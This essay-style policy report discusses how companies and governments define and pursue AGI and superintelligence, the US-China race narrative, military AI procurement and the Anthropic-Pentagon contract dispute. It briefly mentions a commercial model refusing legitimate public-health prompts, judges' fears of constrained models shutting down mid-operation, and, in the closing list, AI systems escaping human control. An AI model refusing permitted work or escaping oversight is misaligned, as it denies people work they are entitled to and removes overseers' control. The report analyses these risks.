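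Microsoft has since built more of the general technology itself. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that the company's superintelligence team is developing its own frontier models and tuning them for particular industries. In October 2026 Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a base model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and needed a quarter of the computing power to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Business Insider. Microsoft also published *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) that month, so it had not given up the medical goal. Some of the products Microsoft wants to sell are "domain specific", but the technology underneath them is general. One of Suleyman's examples, a companion that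 helps anyone learn, plan and get things done, isn't specific to a domain either.

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter from July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described giving each person a system that knows them well and helps them reach their own goals, perhaps through glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who want to direct superintelligence centrally "towards automating all valuable work". The letter is mainly about whom superintelligence would serve, and it neither defines the term nor mentions AGI.

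That contrast has since faded, at least with OpenAI. Altman and Pachocki also reject automating everything, and their "personal AGI" for everyone sounds much like Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence. The two companies now describe similar products using terms for different levels of AI capability.

In September 2026 Meta released a personal agent called Muse, which can browse the web, send email, fill in forms and book travel. According to Zuckerberg's figures, reported in *扎克伯格杀回来了，但Meta还没赢* on the Chinese business site Huxiu (董, 2026), more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up an agent within a month and a half, and about a quarter of them use it daily. Shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is over $200. Muse fits the "personal" half of the slogan well, but a popular shopping assistant is no evidence of superintelligence. Meta would have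 a commercial reason to offer one even if it had no interest in building superintelligence.

Meta spent $34.9 billion, or 54% of its revenue, on capital investment in the third quarter. That doesn't establish which kind of AI it wants to build, because the same data centres can train a more powerful model, run Muse or choose advertisements.

Companies have an obvious reason to prefer "superintelligence", which sounds grander than "AI". In November 2026, Tom's Guide complained in *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had begun using the word on investor calls where they used to say "AI". If companies come to use it for whatever they sell, an announcement that one of them is building superintelligence will reveal very little about its plans.

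### Proposals to stop short

Some campaigners want to stop developers from reaching their stated goals. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI. The ban would cover only systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so an AI medical specialist or shopping agent would remain legal even if its maker called it superintelligence.

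The essay *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, proposes an earlier limit. Aguirre worries most about systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, which he calls "AGI". AlphaFold is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. He would allow systems with one or two of these properties and prohibit those with all three. He would do this mainly through legal liability and limits on computing power, with caps of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it.

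Bengio would remove autonomy and keep the other two properties. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. The first generates theories to explain data, and the second uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Asked whether a new drug is likely to damage the kidneys, it might answer 12%, but it would have no goals of its own, such as getting the drug approved, and would not arrange a trial. Such a system would not have to be narrow, and it could be far better than people at science.

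All these proposals assume that people can keep the categories apart in practice, which may be difficult. Developers now make many narrow products from general models, so banning general systems would also remove the foundation of many specialised ones. Autonomy is also easy to add to a system that only answers questions. Someone could make a Scientist AI the decision-making part of an agent by writing a simple program that asks it which of ten actions would be most likely to raise a company's sales, carries out the best one, reports the result and asks again.

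Customers also want the combination that Aguirre fears. Axios reports that OpenAI designed Astra to work directly inside other software, whereas earlier tools might only have recommended what a person should do. Muse is popular for the same reason.

Limits on computing power also become less effective as algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms get about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^28 operations today, ten times Aguirre's cap, would fit under the cap in about two years.

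Aguirre replies that regulators don't have to identify exactly when a system becomes an AGI, because they can control what is needed to build one. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, so regulators could cap computing power and lower the caps as algorithms improve. Bengio and his co-authors suggest using their system, Scientist AI, as a guardrail for other AI. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the agent could proceed only if the probability was low enough.

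Aguirre is right that a rule can work without a natural boundary. The legal alcohol limit for drivers saves lives even though nothing special happens at that level. But police can test drivers, and ordinary drivers have no great incentive to evade the test, whereas AI developers would have a large one. Suleyman, who shares some of the campaigners' fears, acknowledges that less safe forms of superintelligence may be quicker to develop, and that a solution would need coordination between companies and governments. Similarly, the guardrail protects only against agents whose owners agree to install it.

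### A shared word without a shared goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AGI is a poor goal even apart from its dangers. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. The first is an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word, assume they want the same thing, and never discuss their differences.

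Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that "AGI" tends to hide conflicts between values, including the value judgement in OpenAI's economic definition. They don't object to disputed concepts in general. Researchers also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, and those arguments can be useful because they bring such conflicts into the open. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that incentives, more than scientific or social merit, explain why a goal like AGI catches on.

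Another trap is "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions about its purpose. Researchers use "general" in at least eight senses, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can take in, and its performance on data it has not seen before. A company could sell a hospital an assistant that is "general" in one of these senses without having checked whether it reads drug charts correctly. The group wants researchers to pursue several specific goals by different methods, and to give more disciplines and communities a say in choosing those goals.

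The best reply is that aiming at generality has worked. General models overtook BloombergGPT in finance and Med-PaLM 2 in medicine, while researchers with only specific goals might have kept improving such specialist models separately. A vague aim can also guide precise work. No definition of health satisfies everyone, but doctors run trials with precisely defined outcomes to improve it. Morris and colleagues attempted similar precision for AGI with their grid of levels, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit them with avoiding the illusion of consensus. If the field needs a single unifying goal, the critics suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI.

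This reply is convincing for research, where people can make progress without agreeing on the goal, but much less so where someone needs a yes or no answer on whether a system is AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI needed one, and after seven years they made their payments depend on dates and a cap instead. A law against AGI would need one too, which is a good reason for Aguirre to count computing operations.

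## National strategies and the idea of a race

American officials often describe AI as a race with China, which implies that both countries are pursuing the same endpoint. This claim can be checked against governments' official texts, their public spending, and what companies in each country build. These kinds of evidence can conflict, because a government can publish a strategy it never funds, and companies may pursue something their government hasn't asked for.

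### The United States

The clearest American call for a state AGI programme is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission advises Congress, and its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled the best people at everything would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, which is close to many definitions of superintelligence.

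President Trump's administration did not adopt this target. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published the following July, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI but never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It presents the prize as a market position: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The plan calls for the world's most powerful AI systems and for research into new paradigms, but it identifies today's bottleneck as "the limited and slow adoption of AI", especially in large organisations and in sectors such as health care. Its remedies include relaxed rules for companies that want to test AI, access to leading language models for every federal employee whose work could benefit, and exports of full packages of American chips, models and applications.

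In November 2025, Trump revived the comparison with the Manhattan Project, but for a different goal. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy runs the mission, which trains AI on the government's scientific data to speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The order provides for "domain-specific foundation models" and for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. It doesn't mention AGI, and it makes the work subject to available funding. Automated research is also one of the proposed routes to superintelligence, but there AI would be used to improve AI, whereas Genesis mostly applies it to reactors, materials and molecules.

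Federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to Genesis across 278 projects by July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Some of this may be money that would have gone to science anyway. Darío Gil, the mission's head, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

In September 2026 the White House announced an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal use (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. In December Trump said the technology is "not artificial, it's super", but some agencies still say AI, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion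 among federal agencies*.

American officials began mentioning superintelligence far more often in September 2026, but the government was still funding the same kind of project. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 awards worth $159 million. The winners will use "Super Intelligence" to design enzymes, map underground heat reservoirs, and develop microchips that can survive radiation. These are specialised systems, and some may not be superhuman even at their one task. Counting official mentions of superintelligence would therefore overstate how much American ambitions had changed.

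Several American companies openly aim for AGI or superintelligence, which is much closer to the goal the commission proposed. They also spend far more than the government. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, put the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced for 2026 at $650 billion. By October, Fortune's figures for the four companies' planned capital spending totaled as much as $740 billion, well over a hundred times the commitments to Genesis. Not all of this money is for AGI, but "America is racing to AGI" mainly describes a few companies, which the government helps with permits, energy and trade policy.

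### China

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, took up general AI in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. It told officials to "attach importance to the development of artificial general intelligence" and to guard against risks.

The Politburo's instruction is less definite than it sounds in English. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine that matches human abilities. An official could follow it by supporting a chatbot for schools, banks and factories.

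The AI Plus policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025, is mostly about such uses. It calls for AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for applications such as AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. According to Transformer, the policy never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

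Under its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", in Transformer's translation. Transformer takes this cautious wording as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed to any particular approach. That is plausible, but a government that was serious about AGI and unsure how to build it might also fund several paths at once. One of the plan's target industries is "embodied AI", which acts through a machine such as a robot or car.

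Public spending gives a clearer picture than these phrases. Transformer finds no concerted effort to pool China's computing power, which a large state project to build AGI would probably require. In an article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke likewise see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Support for industry is also scattered. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 80% of the competition for state support is local and that subsidies often go to whole sectors instead of chosen companies.

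China's policy on imported chips is good evidence against a Chinese sprint to AGI, but weak evidence against a long-term Chinese interest in it. When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, China restricted imports to favour its own chipmakers. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with long experience in China, cites remarks by the American commerce secretary suggesting that China had not bought a single H200 by spring 2026. He does so in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay criticising American strategy for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. A government that thought AGI was two years away and would settle the contest would hardly turn down the chips its laboratories needed most. It might well do so if it expected AGI in fifteen years, since by then it would want chips that no foreign power could withhold.

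Chan describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and integration into physical products. Several store the numbers inside a model less precisely, which can halve the memory it needs. Most of the leading developers let anyone download and modify their models, then sell services around them. Others make robotaxis, delivery drones, humanoid robots, and phones on which an assistant can order food by operating the apps. But DeepSeek's founder says he wants to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive says he wants superintelligence.

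### Two countries, two races?

Many analysts conclude from this that the United States and China are running different races. On a Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Chan called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" because its leaders think AI will transform the economy but do not organise policy around one decisive machine. According to CSIS, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu similarly argue that AGI is distracting American companies while China concentrates on near-term applications. Graham Webster of Stanford told Transformer that Americans treat AGI as "a heroic narrative" in which one laboratory or system reaches a frontier and begins a new era. He sees little of this in Chinese discussion.

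In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asks whether America is racing toward the wrong goal. He notes that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while American factories installed about 34,000. He thinks spreading AI through factories may prove more transformative than building a much better chatbot.

The case describes the two countries' emphasis well, but some of the evidence for it is weak. Figures on industrial robots reveal little about AI use, because most of these robots repeat programmed movements with little AI, and China has far more factory workers for them to assist or replace. Froman also attributes targets of 70% and 90% to China's 14th five-year plan, but they come from AI Plus and concern the use of applications, not shares of industrial sectors. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United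 States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, attributes the companies' goal to the government when he writes that Trump's Action Plan condemns international governance as an obstacle to the "singular pursuit of AGI". The plan never mentions AGI.

That confusion matters because the two governments' main texts are similar. The Action Plan and AI Plus both treat expanding the use of AI as urgent, and both governments support open models and want other countries to adopt their technology. American companies and the Chinese government differ much more, and many of these authors are really comparing those two.

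CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects to the thesis more directly. It agrees that China is ahead at spreading AI through society, but denies that China has therefore given up its state-backed pursuit of AGI. It says China is simultaneously backing large language models, brain-inspired systems, combinations of brains and computers, and embodied AI as routes to AGI. Some of China's leading AI scientists, including Ya-Qin Zhang and Tan Tieniu, consider embodied AI the most likely route to an early form of AGI.

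They reason that a machine in the physical world gets an endless supply of new data, receives immediate feedback on its errors, and can pass on what it learns to other machines. A delivery robot in Shenzhen could thus be both a commercial product and an experiment in general intelligence. If these scientists are right, counting China's robots cannot reveal which race the country is in, because the count would be high in either case.

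CSET shows that Chinese researchers see no conflict between the two aims, but scientists' hopes are not the same as the Party's priorities, and researchers everywhere have reason to present their field as leading to something grand. Kulacki's evidence for the opposing view is an unnamed Chinese expert who told a meeting in Tokyo that AGI does not drive Party policy. Neither source is strong. The import limits and the lack of a central computing project are better evidence, and they suggest that AGI is a real but secondary aim of the Chinese state.

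Another difficulty for the different-races thesis is that China's emphasis on efficiency and applications may be a response to scarcity. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and much less capital. Zhipu, one of the best known, had raised about $2 billion by Transformer's count, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. A company with a small budget may focus on efficiency even if it would rather build larger models. Chan accepts that necessity is part of the explanation. If Chinese companies got unlimited chips and spent them on enormous training runs, that would suggest their current emphasis reflects export controls more than their goals. The thesis would look stronger if they used the chips mainly to serve more customers.

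### Who is ahead in adoption?

The different-races thesis also assumes that China is winning its own race, the one for diffusion. CSIS collected three surveys that disagree about this.

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations that use generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Extent of AI use | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
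| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

China is well ahead in the first survey, level in the second and far behind in the third. The surveys disagree partly because the researchers counted different things. If ten people in every 100-person company use AI, all the companies use AI but only 10% of the workers do. A country where many firms have small AI teams will therefore do well in a survey of organisations and badly in a survey of people.

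CSIS calculates that the Microsoft figures imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States, although the percentage of people using AI is higher in the United States. A company that wants data from many users may care about the totals, while an economist studying how deeply AI has entered working life will care about the percentages. The first survey also found American organisations slightly ahead at fully implementing generative AI, even though fewer of them used it at all.

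CSIS concludes that it is unclear whether China has an advantage in diffusion, which seems right for software. China has about 2 million factory robots in operation and the United States has fewer than 400,000, but the United States leads in cloud computing, which makes it easier for ordinary companies to use AI. A government's emphasis on diffusion shows that it wants AI to be widely used, but not that it has succeeded.

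### How the race story reached Washington

Transformer traces the American idea of an AI race to China's 2017 plan. That year, according to a New Yorker report it cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch.

Other companies used the argument for other purposes. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators questioning him about a scandal over Facebook users' data that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors used the same rivalry to argue for more military spending on AI. In 2021, a national commission led by Schmidt warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans" and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.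 Schmidt helped to make the race a national concern, but he now thinks American companies are too preoccupied with AGI.

The goal of the race became more definite under President Biden. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, his administration imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Over the next two years, officials took up the ideas that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a lasting advantage. Together, these ideas made a simple argument for keeping chips from China. Transformer names a network of think tanks, foundations and company leaders that helped to spread them, and discloses that one of the foundations is its main funder.

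Trump's advisers kept the idea of a race but changed its goal. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This goal supports the opposite policy on chip exports. Selling Nvidia's best chips to a Chinese laboratory helps a rival in a race to AGI, but it slightly advances the aim of making everyone depend on American technology.

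Companies also used the story to argue against regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign against a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The campaign warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Action Plan, using the rivalry to support requests as different as faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules.

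This history is a good reason to distrust the story, but it doesn't refute it. People who profit from a warning can still be right, and the companies did not all want the same thing. Anthropic argued for strict export controls, while Nvidia called them "misguided". Many of the critics work together. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the article in The Wire China and the paper behind much of Transformer's account, and Transformer quotes Chan as well. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if several separate investigations had reached the same conclusion.

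The idea of a race is not purely American either. R. David Edelman, a former adviser to President Obama who appeared with Chan on the Brookings podcast, agreed that "race" oversimplifies. But he thought Washington often used the idea to justify policies after the fact, whereas in China a race was more "baked into the dynamic" of politics and economics. China's goal for 2030 supports his view, since becoming a world leader implies comparison with other countries.

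### Other targets

Smaller powers show more clearly that a state can have an ambitious AI policy without trying to build AGI first. In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, including ones led by LG and SK Telecom, to develop national foundation models, so that the country would have a good model that no foreign supplier could switch off. The ministry wanted the models to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading foreign ones. Korea could meet this target without ever taking the lead, and the target rises whenever an American or Chinese company releases something better.

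India has concentrated on access to AI. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The largest share pays for computing power that start-ups and researchers can rent cheaply. The mission also supports models for India's many languages. An average model that understands Odia is more useful to a farmer who speaks only that language than a more capable model that doesn't.

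The United Arab Emirates wants to host AI data centres and make heavy use of AI. In May 2025 it announced plans with the United States for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Abu Dhabi's government also plans to spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) by 2027 to build AI into all its services. The Emirates' policy leaves the building of superintelligence to others but does not oppose it, and the country would profit if an American company built one, because the state-backed investor MGX has bought a stake in OpenAI.

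### Is there a finish line?

The Action Plan compares the AI race to the space race, which had an unusually clear finish when an American walked on the Moon. "Dominance" in AI has no comparable finish, because a country with the largest AI ecosystem this year can lose that lead next year. China's targets for 2027 and 2030 have dates, but China could meet them whatever the United States did.

AGI might have served as a common finish line if people could agree on when someone had reached it. Froman asked in 2025 how anyone would know, and a year later people disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra qualified. Neither government changed its strategy as if the race were over. A month after Astra's release, the Department of Energy still described its awards as a way to strengthen American leadership.

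The two countries do compete for users. Graylin distinguishes a simple race to a benchmark, an arms race, an innovation race that many can win, and a platform race, in which success depends on how many people build on a technology. Sacks's "technology stack" and China's downloadable models compete in a platform race. When a developer in Kenya chooses between Alibaba's Qwen and an American model, one country gains a user the other wanted. The two countries can compete in this way for decades without pursuing the same final form of AI.

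#### Frontier research and diffusion

The different-races thesis can suggest that a country must choose between better models and wider use. In the short run, training new models and serving current customers do compete for chips, electricity and engineers. Chan worries that data centres built in the hope of AGI could crowd out the rest of the American economy.

Over a longer period, better general models lead to better narrow products, and customers' payments help fund the next model. The benefits also cross borders. Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Qwen, so the diffusion of AI in America draws partly on Chinese research. In the other direction, Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of large-scale "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of the Chinese laboratories'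 success, since they also publish real innovations.

A country could therefore let others pay for frontier development and follow a few months behind. Edelman says that some American companies are uneasy about Chinese open models but use them anyway, because they cost about 5% as much and the work doesn't require AGI. Following is a sensible strategy if a few months rarely matter, but a terrible one if the first superintelligence gives its owner a permanent advantage. The value of diffusion partly depends on this disputed claim, which also drives the race to AGI.

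#### Can belief create a race?

Graylin uses a puzzle from game theory, the Stag Hunt, to argue for cooperation. Two hunters can work together to catch a stag, which feeds each for a month, or separately hunt hares, which feed each for a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In his analogy, the stag is superintelligence and the hares are practical applications, and America is hunting the stag alone while China collects hares.

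The analogy has an important flaw, because nobody in the puzzle can catch the stag alone, whereas Graylin gives no reason why one country could not build a superintelligence by itself. Unlike a hunter who fails to catch the stag, American companies also earn money along the way by selling each model they build.

The Stag Hunt fits agreements about safety better, because limits on dangerous development do little good if only one side observes them. Suppose that a working agreement is worth 4 units to each country, racing is worth 1, and keeping to limits that the other ignores is worth 0. If a government thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is p, cooperating is worth 4 × p on average, so it is the better choice only when p is above one quarter. Two governments that both want an agreement will still race if each sees only a 20% chance that the other will cooperate, and each will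 then take the other's racing as confirmation that it was right.

At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. American chip controls have also encouraged Beijing to build an independent chip industry, which will make later controls less effective.

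But belief has not been enough to produce the race that Americans feared. Altman claimed in 2017 that China had a Manhattan Project for AI, and after nine years of such warnings there is still no public sign of one. Expectations of a race can also weaken. Transformer cites a 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who would lead the American side, had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

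## Defence policy and spending

Armed forces pay for AI that they intend to use, so their purchases are more direct evidence about the shared-endpoint claim than speeches about a race. They buy different kinds of AI for different uses. A drone needs a small program that can do one job after its radio link fails, while headquarters staff want a model that can help with almost any document. Some strategists think superintelligence is the only AI that will matter in the end, and that their own country must have it first.

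### Narrow systems for the field

Project Maven, one of the American military's best-known AI programmes, began with the single task of helping analysts review drone video. Drones had recorded millions of hours of it, far more than analysts could watch. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, set up a team in a Department of Defense memo to automate part of the work. The team's immediate aim was to detect 38 classes of objects, according to a department account from that year.

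A short list like this makes a system testable. Suppose the military requires a program to miss fewer than 1% of the objects in each class. About 300 test images in a row without a miss would establish this for one class with 95% confidence, so 38 classes would need at least 11,400 images. The images must also resemble the conditions in which the military will use the program, since one that works over desert may fail over snow. The same calculation isn't possible for a general model, because it has no fixed list of tasks.

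Narrow systems are also easier to review legally. Many states check whether their forces could lawfully use a new weapon before they field it. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also required realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Reviewers can specify where a narrow system may operate and what it may do there. They have much less information about a model whose developers are still discovering its abilities.

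A general model can also be too large to run on a drone. At one byte per parameter, Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, while a small onboard computer may have 8 gigabytes. The drone could send its video to a data centre instead, but an enemy can jam the link. Smaller general models may eventually ease this problem. For now, a general model is more useful for helping to build the drone's narrow model, for example by labelling its training images.

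### General models for headquarters

Maven has since become much broader. DefenseScoop (2026) obtained a memo of March 9, 2026 in which Steve Feinberg, the current deputy secretary, made the Maven Smart System an official programme with stable funding and described it as a tool for command and control. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

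The Maven Smart System is a software platform from Palantir that connects many sources of data and separate tools. Its general abilities came partly from a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude, which helped to sort and analyse information. Nobody trained Maven's video program to do these other tasks, so the platform is not a clear example of a narrow system growing into a general one.

Military headquarters have good reasons to want general-purpose models. An officer might summarise a treaty, check a fuel estimate and rewrite a training schedule in one morning, and no ministry would commission a separate program for each task. Headquarters also have electricity, networks and people who can check the output. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude (Amodei,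 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set up seven projects. One is meant to find new ways of fighting with AI-enabled systems, and others apply AI agents to planning and office work. The project with the widest reach, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. About 1.3 million people had used it within five months, according to *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, which also names eight companies that will supply AI for classified networks. The platform first offered Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok were added in August, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

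These numbers measure how many people have tried the models, not how much the models help. The department counted hundreds of thousands of AI agents on GenAI.mil, yet one official complained months later of being unable to build agents there. The official, whom Vincent (2026) quotes in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, needed four hours on government systems for work that took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription.

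The strategy tries to close this gap by requiring suppliers to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. This deadline is hard to combine with the careful testing that suits narrow systems. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, had just created a team to assess the department's AI models and given it until 2028 to assess the major systems. If the department keeps to its 30-day rule, it will have replaced today's models several times by then.

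### The dispute with Anthropic

A program that only recognises 38 kinds of object in drone video can't read citizens' email, so its design limits its use. A general model might help with either job, so any limit on its use has to come from its training, the software around it or a contract. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over such a contract.

According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful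 uses", and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide it without the restrictions. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the military, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical, but said that today's frontier models were not reliable enough for them. Anthropic refused, and the administration designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

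The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* supports the government, arguing that a company may decline the military's business but shouldn't become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because the people who decide how to fight should answer to voters. This is a serious argument for choosing another supplier, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so. The courts had to decide whether the government could also label the company a risk.

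The two courts ruled differently under the two laws. On August 27 the Californian court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

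How realistic that worry is depends on whether the constraints are in the contract, the monitoring software or the model's training. Anthropic could not enforce its contract terms by technical means or see how the military used Claude, and the monitoring software in the government version could not interrupt the model. But training can make a model refuse requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was not using the government version.

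Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the appeals judges also raised a broader concern at the May hearing. Gregory Katsas called the model unpredictable, and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions apply equally to the models that replaced Claude. In the Californian case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

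The Pentagon planned to remove Claude by the end of August but took until early October because Claude was built into several systems, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean report based on a BBC report. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

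Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, told reporters that the mistake had been to rely on a single model, whoever made it. He chose to use several general models from different companies instead. Neither side in the dispute proposed that the military go back to narrow programs for this work. Even after the ban, the government was discussing sensitive uses of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

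### The argument for getting there first

A chatbot that saves staff time doesn't have to be the first of its kind. The military case for superintelligence, by contrast, is mostly about being first, and it has three steps:

1. AI that automates AI research makes a small lead grow.
2. The leading country turns its better AI into better weapons and defences.
3. It uses these to stop anyone else from catching up.

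Suppose a country automates AI research six months before its rival, and its research then goes ten times as fast. By the time the rival does the same, the leader has made another five years' worth of progress at the old pace. So the first step works if automation speeds up research that much.

The second step is slower, because a design for a better aircraft still needs a factory, test flights and trained crews. Cyber attack is an exception, since software needs none of these. The third step requires overcoming a rival's nuclear weapons. If a country had a 90% chance of finding each of a rival's ten missile submarines, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 35% chance of finding them all. A superintelligence might do much better, but a government would have to be very sure of that before it risked nuclear retaliation against its cities.

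Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, treat sudden dominance as one danger among several in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Their five problems are:

- a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage;
- broader shifts in the balance of power between countries;
- help for non-experts who want to build weapons of mass destruction;
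- artificial systems that act on their own and escape human control;
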